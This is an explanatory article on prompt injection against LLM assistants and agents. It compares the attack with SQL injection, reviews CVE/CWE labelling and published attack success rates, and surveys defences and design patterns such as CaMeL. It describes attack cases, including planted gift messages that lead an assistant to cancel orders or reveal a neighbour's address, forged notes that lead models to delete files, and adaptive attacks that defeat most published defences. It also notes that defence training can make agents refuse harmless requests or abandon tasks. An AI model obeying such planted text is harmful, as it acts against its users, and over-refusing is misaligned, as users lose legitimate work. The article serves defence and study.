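| Design | What an attacker can influence | Effect of adding an ownership check |
|---|---|---|
| SQL joined from strings | The whole query, by typing SQL | The attacker can rewrite the check too |
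| Parameterised query | The order number, by typing it | Blocks other customers' orders |
| Query written by the model | The whole query, through any text the model reads | Works only if ordinary code adds it |
| Fixed query, number from the model | The order number, through any text the model reads | Blocks other customers' orders |

Even with the check, the fourth design has a problem if the function does more than look things up, such as cancelling orders. A gift message could lead the model to cancel one of Maria's own orders, and the check would pass because the order is hers. The secret token that protects websites against cross-site request forgery wouldn't help, because the shop's assistant legitimately acts with Maria's login and would send the token with the misled call too. The shop would have to ask Maria to confirm the cancellation.

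### Where the comparison with SQL breaks down

To exploit a classic database injection flaw, an attacker has to type something that the database's grammar treats as the end of a value, often a quotation mark. A model's context has no such grammar, so the attacker has no value to break out of and the developer has no list of characters to escape.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to individual CVEs, nonetheless describes prompt injection as a failure to neutralise input. Its entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, gives the example of an application that asks a model to explain the difference between two numbered weaknesses. An attacker adds a request for a pirate-themed poem to one of the numbers, and the model writes the poem. The entry suggests accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits, which works because the application needs nothing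 else. The same fix would not work for the shop's chat box, which has to accept sentences. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective, which is fair for numbers but much too optimistic for prose. The casual note that led Leong's models to delete files contained nothing that a list of forbidden characters would catch.

SQL injection is also more predictable. A string that works once will normally keep working until somebody changes the software or the database. The planted concert review in TicketOracle worked on Llama only some of the time. Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian left that randomness at each model's default setting to match ordinary use.

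Classic injection can also have a delayed effect. In *second-order* SQL injection, a program stores an attacker's text safely, and another part of the program later adds it to a query. MITRE's CWE-1426, the entry for unvalidated model output, compares many reported prompt injections with this attack because the vulnerable component receives the attacker's text from the model instead of directly. The comparison is limited because a stored fragment of SQL must reach the query with its syntax intact, while a false payment address in an assistant's memory can cause harm however the model rephrases the sentence around it.

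Repairing the sink also doesn't stop the model from misreading its context. Semantic Kernel no longer runs code hidden in a city name, but a planted review could still lead a hotel agent to search the wrong city or recommend a bad hotel. With classic injection, once the database reliably treats the attacker's input as a value, the attacker can influence only that value.

### The NCSC's argument

In an article published on 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. David C wrote it in response to security professionals who know web applications well and assume the two are conceptually similar.

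David C argues that databases distinguish between instructions, which the engine carries out, and data, which it stores or uses in a query. A parameterised query enforces that existing distinction. A language model has no such distinction because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can try to add one on top by detecting injections, training models to give priority to instructions, or marking which text is data. These measures can reduce the number of successful attacks, but David C sees a good chance that none will ever prevent them all.

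The article therefore recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead of a victim of code injection. The comparison is inexact because Tymshare's programmers could have repaired their compiler by making it track whose authority it was using. David C calls models "inherently confusable" because they have no such repair, so developers have to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

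According to the article, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few of them had protected themselves. A decade of breaches followed before better defaults made the flaw rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave as companies add models to most of their applications. But Malwarebytes, a security company, notes that people still find SQL injection flaws 27 years after the first documented exploit in 1998. If so, the outlook is somewhat worse than David C suggests, since even a flaw with a complete fix has lasted for decades.

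The gpt-oss models, for example, responded to role labels in the WhoWins tests, so it is too strong to say that models make no distinction between data and instructions in practice. But this behavior is a learned preference, and David C's argument, which is explicitly about current models, depends only on the lack of a guarantee that they will make the distinction.

MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, an April 2026 overview of weaknesses in AI products, suggests that the split between control and data may be less deep than people working on AI suppose, because the catalogue describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. That is a reasonable way to organise a catalogue, but it doesn't give developers a way to prevent the behaviour, because they can't correct a model's responses to future inputs as they would correct a faulty line of code.

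### The case for conventional bugs

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian focus instead on the components that the model's output reaches. In their account, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already vulnerable, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. They examine eight kinds of web flaw, from SQL injection to server-side request forgery, and find a conventional weakness in each. In the forged-memory scenario, the attack doesn't begin with prompt injection. They consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection because, unlike rules in a prompt, these checks don't depend on the model's compliance.

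Microsoft attributes both Semantic Kernel flaws to "agent architecture and tool design" and says that neither was a bug in the model. The repairs support this, since developers had to upgrade the framework, as they would for any other flaw, but not rewrite their agents. More generally, Microsoft advises treating every argument that a model can influence as though an attacker had written it.

According to minutes of the CVE Board, which runs the CVE catalogue, its working group on AI also finds that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a similar position.

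These judgments partly reflect what the researchers chose to study. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian chose attacks with a counterpart in traditional web security and excluded programs that models write. Microsoft's researchers were searching frameworks for ways to run code. Neither project set out to count cases like the false answer about vacancies, which involves no faulty code.

### Do the two views conflict?

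Neither Microsoft nor Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian mention David C's article, but one way to compare the positions is to imagine that one half of the chain works perfectly.

Some flaws in applications built on language models are conventional bugs that would remain even if models never mistook an outsider's text for the user's request. A user could still type code in place of a city and have the old version of Semantic Kernel run it. The public chatbot that Sumit Shah examined would still give out strangers' addresses, because it never checked who was asking.

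Now suppose instead that models still make mistakes but every sink handles every value safely. Some failures remain that nobody can patch by repairing an interpreter. The planted job advert still hides the vacancies, and Cursor still sends the user's email to the address planted in a malicious tool description. A coding assistant may still leave out a safety check because somebody renamed a variable.

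The two views mostly describe different halves of the chain, and they lead to similar practical advice. Microsoft warns developers that "your LLM is not a security boundary", and David C wants safeguards that don't rely on a model. They differ more over when a fix is complete. As Microsoft says, removing the file-transfer function from the model's tools ended that particular attack. In David C's view, the agent is still exposed through its remaining tools, and the developer has to judge whether that exposure is acceptable.

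The comparison with SQL helps developers decide how a function should handle a model's output, but it misleads those who expect to find a placeholder for the context. OWASP also states in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing.

### One incident under several labels

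Suppose Maria's shop has no ownership check, and a gift message leads the assistant to look up order 5013 and read out the neighbour's address. Under the OWASP categories that Respan describes, the misreading is prompt injection (first on the list), the disclosed address is sensitive information disclosure (second), and the assistant's ability to read every customer's orders is excessive agency (third). Excessive agency covers unnecessary functions, permissions and autonomy, regardless of why the model misbehaved.

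If the model's output had also contained SQL that the shop added to a query, a fourth category would apply. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient checking of a model's output before other components receive it. That category was fifth in 2025 and is now tenth. The identifiers changed with the ranking, so "LLM06" in a security report that gives no year could refer to excessive agency or, in the new edition, uncontrolled use of computing resources.

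An analyst using MITRE's catalogue could instead file the incident under prompt injection (CWE-1427), missing authorisation (CWE-862) or execution with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250). MITRE lists all three among general weaknesses that appear in AI products, and also puts CWE-1427 in a group for weaknesses specific to AI. It acknowledges that distinguishing AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses is still difficult.

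The label matters because it suggests a repair. Calling the flaw "prompt injection" may lead a team to filter gift messages or reword the developer's instructions, while "missing authorisation" points directly to the ownership check. That check would also stop Maria from getting her neighbour's order just by asking for it. But a team that records only the missing authorisation may close the case without noticing that the same gift message could cancel Maria's own orders.

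The catalogue gives analysts conflicting guidance. MITRE allows them to use CWE-1427 for real vulnerabilities, but warns that an indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as a source the developer should not have trusted. It also files CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection, which is close to the comparison David C objects to. In the entry for unvalidated output, MITRE tells analysts to classify most prompt injections under the general category of command injection and discourages them from using the entry. That advice may be outdated, because MITRE created the entry in July 2024, four months before it published CWE-1427. Analysts have used the entry anyway, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three CVEs under it, including one in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

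Version 5.0 of the catalogue, announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) on 28 October, lets editors record that two weaknesses overlap. That would suit these entries better than a strict hierarchy, but CWE-1427 is still listed under command injection.

Counting incidents by label is unreliable. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 CVEs under CWE-1427. One, published on 3 December, concerns how IBM's operating system IBM i calls a library. Its description doesn't mention a model, so the label is probably wrong. The flaw that let Copilot edit its own settings depended on prompt injection but is labelled as command injection.

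OWASP had a similar problem with its 2026 ranking. Respan reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be true, but a low count alone doesn't show whether a risk is well defended or rare. The count would also be lower if databases filed attacks under the sink they reached.

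### Severity scores, tests and patches

It is hard to judge a flaw's severity from its category. MITRE calls the consequences of prompt injection entirely contextual, because the same weakness might produce an offensive remark in one application and remote code execution in another. A severity score therefore has to be specific to the product, and sometimes to the model.

A recent example is CVE-2026-136267, which Amazon published on 25 November 2026. It affected Kiro Web, a service where coding agents work in a hosted development environment. If an agent repeated an attacker's text back to the user, the service could mishandle markup in the reply and run the attacker's commands in that environment. In CIRCL's list, the flaw is labeled as both operating-system command injection and prompt injection. According to the record, the attack depended on agents running specific models, and it lists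 five, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon has fixed the flaw, and customers don't have to do anything.

Amazon scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual scoring system, and 7.5 under version 4.0. The versions use different formulas, so the scores needn't agree. But version 4.0 also has a separate field for conditions that an attack depends on, which Amazon marked as "present", presumably because the attack depends on a model. Under version 3.1, Amazon rated the attack's complexity as low, and the score doesn't visibly reflect that dependence. Neither version has a field for how often a model complies, so an attack that works once in fifty attempts can get the same score as one that always works.

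Testers benefit from examining the sink without any model, by calling the lookup function directly with hostile strings and other customers' order numbers. If the function handles all of them correctly, the result holds whichever model the shop uses later. Testing only through the chat box can miss a bug. Someone who had tried TicketOracle's attacks only with Claude Opus 4.6 would have recorded no successes, although the tool behind it would fetch any address.

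The model's own behaviour needs repeated tests. MITRE advises running each test case several times, and again whenever the model or its weights change. "Several" can easily be too few. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

`(1 − p)^n`

An attack that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten clean trials are weak evidence against a success rate that high. A hundred clean trials lower the equivalent upper limit on the success rate from 26% to about 3%. But an attacker who can try a 3% attack a hundred times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also change their text between attempts, so these figures may understate the risk.

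The same distinction applies to patching. A company can check whether it has installed the repaired version of a library, but a model's tendency to follow planted text has no version number to check. NVIDIA argues that failures of this kind, such as those caused by adversarial prompts, don't fit the definition of a CVE. A company that tracks its risks through CVEs will see each vulnerable sink as a separate, solved problem, and it may overlook a change of model. Before Amazon's fix, a Kiro Web subscriber who switched to one of the five named models could have become vulnerable without any change to Kiro's code.

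When an attack is unreliable, the attacker will probably have to refine the text before it works. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because a run of failed calls may reveal the attempt early. Logging helps most when the attacker tests on the live application. Someone who can test on a private copy, as in *XOXO*, may leave no failures for the victim to find.

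## How often models are misled, and what training and filters change

The same model can look immune to prompt injection in one test and highly vulnerable in another. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

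### What a success rate counts

A researcher testing an assistant like the shop's needs a task from the user, a planted text that serves an attacker's goal, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Suppose the customer asks when an order will arrive, and the attacker has planted a gift message with an instruction to cancel it. After each run, ordinary code can check whether the order still exists. The attack success rate is the share of runs that end with the order cancelled.

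It also matters whether the customer got an answer. An assistant that stops work whenever a gift message looks odd won't cancel an order by mistake, but it also won't tell customers when their parcels are due. Lipeng He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure two more rates in *PIPETTE*. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and *benign utility* is the same share in runs without an attack. Tests of jailbreaking don't need the first rate, since a model that refuses a harmful request has done the right thing, whereas an agent that meets an indirect injection has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the rest of the page.

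Tests differ in how strictly they define a successful attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. An attack counted only if it worked and stayed hidden from the user. In the shop test above, a cancellation would count even if the assistant mentioned it to the customer, so the same model would probably score worse there. The competition is more independent than a developer's own test, but not entirely independent, because staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes that test AI co-wrote the paper.

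### One attempt or two hundred

Attackers can usually try more than once. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

The success rate for a single attempt does not predict the rate after many attempts. Ten independent attempts at 17.8% would give about an 86% chance of at least one success, which is more than the test found after 200. So the attempts can't all have had the same independent chance of success. Probably some scenarios failed quickly while others withstood almost every attempt. An application's risk may therefore be well above or below the average, and its developer can't tell which from the average alone.

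A *static* attack uses injections written in advance, often for some other model, and repeating one mostly tests whether the attacker gets lucky. An adaptive attack is harder to resist. Lipeng He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" both for an attacker who knows how the defence works and for one who watches the agent and rewrites the injection after each failure. A serious attacker could do both. Stopping every static attack may therefore show only that a defence works against older attacks.

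Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret if the task, the planted text and the number of attempts all change at once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method from a study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time.

### What the developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the share of indirect injections withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attacks. The earlier figure for indirect injections, 96.23%, matches the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

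These gains are very large, but the tests somewhat favour the model. OpenAI generates the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also trains its models against, and a model may resist a familiar attacker better than a new one. To guard against this in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. It has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, so a high score on an old test is now weak evidence that a model resists injection.

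Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built by Gray Swan. According to The Decoder, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. These figures can be compared with each other but not with OpenAI's 0.21%, which is an average over single attacks by a different attacker on different tasks.

In Anthropic's own browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, this result is still consistent with Opus 5 being vulnerable in about 2% of similar ones.

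Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that preceded Fable 5.2, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on the external benchmark. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. These are separate tests, so a model could improve on an injection benchmark while becoming more likely to accept such claims. That matters because an attacker can plant a false claim of authorisation as easily as an order, as Leong's forged notes about deleting files showed.

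VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents as of June 2026 and found no injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models, the generation before Gemini 4. It also found that OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of application, while Anthropic covered four kinds and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts.

### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest defence is for the application to mark text that comes from outside, for example by putting a border around a retrieved page or inserting a recurring symbol between its words. The developer then instructs the model not to follow orders in marked text. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft tested several versions of this method, called spotlighting, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on the GPT models of the time from more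 than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

A developer can mark text this way without access to the model's weights, and it uses only some extra tokens. The version that encodes the whole document has a bigger drawback, because weaker models struggle to read the result. Marking also helps when there is no attacker, as in Panthi and colleagues' tests with pasted text.

But the marks are themselves tokens, and the model relies only on the developer's instructions to interpret them. An attacker who knows about the marks can write the injection to account for them.

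### Training a model to rank its sources

Training can make a model more consistent about which instructions it follows. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 on it. They generated conversations in which text from a lower-ranked source conflicted with the developer's instructions, and trained the model to answer as though the conflicting text weren't there. When the lower-ranked instruction agreed with the higher one, they trained the model to follow it. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests, and the model also resisted some kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. However, the training also led the model to sometimes refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

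Later methods differ mainly in what the model learns from. Lipeng He and colleagues describe two of them. StruQ trains a model on the answers it should give despite the planted text, and SecAlign trains it to prefer an answer that serves the user over one that follows the planted text. Other methods use *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries a task and receives a reward based on the result.

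Such rewards can train an agent to give up too easily. If one score covers a whole run of twenty steps, the score doesn't show which step caused the failure. Since abandoning the task reliably avoids a hijacking, the agent may learn to do that whenever a document looks suspicious. Its attack success rate will then be very low, and the problem will show only in the two utility rates.

Even thorough training on the hierarchy would do little against false claims or renamed variables, which contain no instruction for the model to ignore.

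### Giving data a different form

The ASIDE paper uses the SEP score to measure how well models separate instructions from data. Its method changes the model itself. Ordinarily, each token enters a model as a fixed list of numbers called an *embedding*, so the word "delete" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. The model can tell which it is only from the surrounding tokens.

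ASIDE gives every token two forms. Tokens in the instructions keep their usual embeddings. For tokens in the data, the software takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

`(a, b) → (−b, a)`

A rotation changes the direction of every embedding but preserves its length and the angles between rotated embeddings. Words with similar embeddings therefore remain similar in their data forms, so the model can still interpret the text. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The developers then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples of instructions and data so that it learns to use both forms.

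The resulting models scored better on SEP than conventionally trained ones, without losing general ability. They also resisted prompt injection better, although their training had included no attacks. This is promising because the signal is present in every token from the first layer on, and an attacker can't imitate it by writing in a certain style or typing a fake role marker.

The main drawback is that somebody has to retrain the model, which a developer who rents one from OpenAI or Anthropic can't do. The application also has to decide in advance which text is data. That is easy for a web page that needs a summary, but harder for an email that the user may want answered, as in Kariyappa and Suh's example. And although the signal is unmistakable, the model can still fail to act on it, so the method only makes the model less likely to follow an order in its data.

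### Detectors and filters

A detector checks text before the main model reads it and leaves that model unchanged. It is usually a small model that classifies each document as safe or suspicious. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) cites PromptGuard as an example of a defence that becomes less useful under attack, because it discards the whole email along with the injection. This stops the attack, but the user doesn't get the summary of the email they asked for. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could use this to make an assistant ignore genuine messages.

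DataFilter, which Yizhu Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a language model trained on simulated attacks to remove only the injected instructions from retrieved text. It receives the user's request along with the text, so it can in principle keep cooking instructions when the user has asked for a recipe. Across several benchmarks, it reduced attack success rates to near zero while the main model remained about as useful as before. It also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

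The application has to run a second model over everything it retrieves, which takes time and money. An attacker can also try to mislead the filter, as with Pedro and colleagues' guard. The filter may delete legitimate text by mistake, and the user may never find out. If it removes a sentence from a contract because the sentence looks like an order to the reader, the summary will be wrong, and attack success rates don't measure that kind of error.

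Developers often combine a filter with training, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helped. Anthropic separated their effects in a test of its Chrome extension, comparing each model without safeguards, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. The attacker in the test tried and combined many techniques already known to work. A published figure is much more useful when it separates the model from its safeguards, because a developer who rents only the model may not get the safeguards.

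### The attacker moves second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The defences included spotlighting, training methods such as StruQ, and several detectors. Most of their inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

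The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The human attackers defeated every defence they faced.

The original evaluations mostly used static attacks, often from collections older than the defence. The defences did work against those attacks, so the evaluations weren't dishonest. The title refers to an advantage attackers have in practice, since a developer must release a defence before anybody can study it, and the attacker can then take as long as they like.

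Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and many attempts, which someone who plants one review on a ticket website may not have. A defence that forces an attacker to make hundreds of attempts is still useful. The study also predates the models in the developers' recent reports, and it tested neither ASIDE nor DataFilter. Neither would necessarily fail in the same way, but most of the 12 defences in the study also had near-zero attack success rates on standard benchmarks.

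*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, concludes that making models more robust is not enough on its own and that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component.

### When more attacks make a weaker agent

If static attacks are too easy, developers can train models on harder ones. They run an automated attacker against their own agent, collect every injection that works, and train the agent to resist them. An attacker that finds more injections would presumably lead to a stronger agent.

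Lipeng He and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith was much more successful over 560 practice tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's attacks, and tried three new attacks on both copies. The last row gives the result for the most successful of the three.

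| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks hijacked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, probably because both tools are rewarded for successful attacks, so once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps using it. Each tool has a check meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers noticed that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of its attacks may therefore be the same attack in different words, and an agent trained to resist them may have learned to resist only that one.

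The test used only 40 tasks, so the percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks, and a gap of eight could easily be chance. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out. They had also picked tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model, so both rates are higher than they would be on ordinary work. The result suggests that the number of attacks in a training set, which companies like to quote, is a poor measure of how much the agent learned from them. It doesn't mean that developers should collect fewer attacks.

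The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by how they override the user's task and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new way to do so. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it, and corrects individual tokens instead of scoring the whole run. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks, static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who could rewrite their injections over about 250 attempts hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

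The training didn't make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Without an attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. The benchmark has 97 tasks, so the difference is only three tasks, which is too small to treat as an improvement.

### Ten million requests a day

A failure rate of 0.21% sounds negligible, and for a single user it may be. For a large service, the expected number of successful attacks is

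`requests × share that contain an injection × attack success rate`

The second factor is the hardest to know. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million, while Check Point flagged nearly 1% of the prompts it observed as long malicious ones. The table assumes a service that handles ten million requests a day and uses these two figures as rough limits, with one in 10,000 in between. The last two columns use OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

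| Requests with an injection | Injections a day | Successes a day at 3.77% | Successes a day at 0.21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 80 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 38 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 3,770 | 210 |

In the middle row, the better model still follows an outsider's instructions about 770 times a year. The true number could be much lower because most injections on the web, unlike GPT-Red's attacks, are crude or meant only to annoy crawlers. TechRepublic rightly warns that OpenAI's percentages aren't probabilities of a breach. Many of the successful attacks would also do no harm in an assistant with harmless tools.

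Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose a detector catches every injection in the middle row and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests. It will stop 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests a day, so about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Few published tests are large enough to rule out a 1% false alarm rate. The guard that Pedro and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%.

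The calculated rate of 0.21% is an average, and some injections may succeed more often than others. Every injection might work about once in 480 attempts, or one injection in 480 might work every time. In the first case, an attacker who emails the same text to 10,000 users of an assistant can expect to mislead it about 21 times. In the second, most attackers fail, but an attacker who first tests enough texts on a private account can find a text that works and mislead the assistant of everyone who receives the email.

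## Limits enforced outside the model

If one email can mislead every recipient's assistant, the damage depends on what those assistants can do next. Ordinary code can limit their actions, and those limits hold however the attacker words the email.

Suppose that Nadia has an assistant that reads her mailbox, calendar and files, and sends email in her name. Today she gives it three jobs:

- send her schedule to her boss;
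- send Bob the document he asked for at their last meeting, finding his address and the document's name in the meeting notes;
- do the ten small tasks listed in an email from a colleague.

Strangers can send her emails and calendar invitations, and several people can edit the meeting notes.

### Controls at the sink

The simplest limits apply where the model's output reaches a sink. Each control stops one kind of failure and leaves another.

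| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed query template | A rewritten query | A valid value that selects the wrong record |
| Parser with an allow-list | Destructive queries and hidden code | Permitted queries that read too much |
| Read-only database role | Any change to the data | Reading whatever the role can read |
| Output encoding | Scripts running in the browser | False or confidential text in the reply |
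| Sandbox | Code reaching the host machine | Misuse of the data inside the sandbox |
| Ownership check | Access to other people's records | Unwanted actions on the user's own |
| Network restrictions | Requests to unapproved addresses | Leaks through approved ones |

Some of these limits work best together. A parser that rejects destructive queries may miss one, but a read-only role would still block the change because the database enforces it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend both, along with a list of the parts of the database the model may query. Neither the parser nor the role distinguishes between customers, so the shop still needs its ownership check.

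The recommended policy for network access is to block everything by default and permit only the destinations the application needs. The application also has to find out where an address leads before checking it, because an approved address may redirect to a forbidden one. The EchoLeak attack got past a restriction of this kind through an approved service.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes SQL and then analyses the results in Python. A sandbox keeps the Python away from production systems without making the agent less useful, but the code can still copy confidential rows into a chart. The paper also recommends replacing general commands with narrower ones. For example, `find` can run other programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool that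 only searches. Developers have to repeat this work for each new ability, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance".

An operating system can also limit which functions an agent may call. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo, using a small operating-system kernel that lets a program use only what it has explicit permission for. Fewer attacks succeeded when the kernel permitted only the functions each task needed. The model saw the same prompt and the full list of functions in every run, so the permissions must explain the drop. But somebody has to know in advance which functions a task needs, and if it needs the one that sends email, an attacker can still exploit that function.

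Nadia's assistant could have all of these controls and still send a confidential file to a stranger, because the address is valid, the file is hers, and the assistant is meant to send email.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that achieve this to different degrees.

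| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Alter the text or recipient of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each message and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Get itself sorted wrongly |
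| Dual LLM | One model calls tools but never reads outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a whole program in advance | Falsify the values the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply, since only the request is gone |

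With an action-selector, the assistant could open Nadia's calendar for her but couldn't summarise it. Plan-then-execute handles the first job with two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email her boss. A malicious invitation can't add a third call, but it can change the contents of the email. Map-reduce would suit a request to find all the invoices in her mailbox, because each email needs only a yes or no.

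Context-minimisation is meant to defend against hostile requests. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to persuade it to give a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the model's context before the model writes the reply.

They also suggest a design for SQL agents that would prevent the planted job advert from hiding the vacancies. A model writes the query and the code that displays the result, but no model reads the rows. The planted advert would appear as one odd advert among the others. The drawback is that the agent can't detect when a result fails to answer the question, so it can't respond by trying another query.

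None of the patterns allows Nadia's third job in full, because the right actions depend on the contents of her colleague's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for an email assistant, since untrusted text should rarely determine which actions it takes. But they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model.

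### CaMeL step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed separating the model that acts from the model that reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, extended the idea with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL using the request about Bob's document.

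The planning model receives Nadia's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = get_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("document Bob asked for", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=get_file(title))
```

Nobody has opened the meeting notes yet, so nothing in them can add a step.

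CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable and never passes them to the planning model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and fills in `address` and `title`. An attacker who has edited the notes can make this model return the attacker's address. In the dual LLM pattern, the document would then go to the attacker.

CaMeL prevents this with labels, which it calls *capabilities*. The interpreter attaches them to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels, so the address counts as untrusted, like the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might, for instance, allow the assistant to send a file only to people who already have access to it. If the attacker's address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Nadia.

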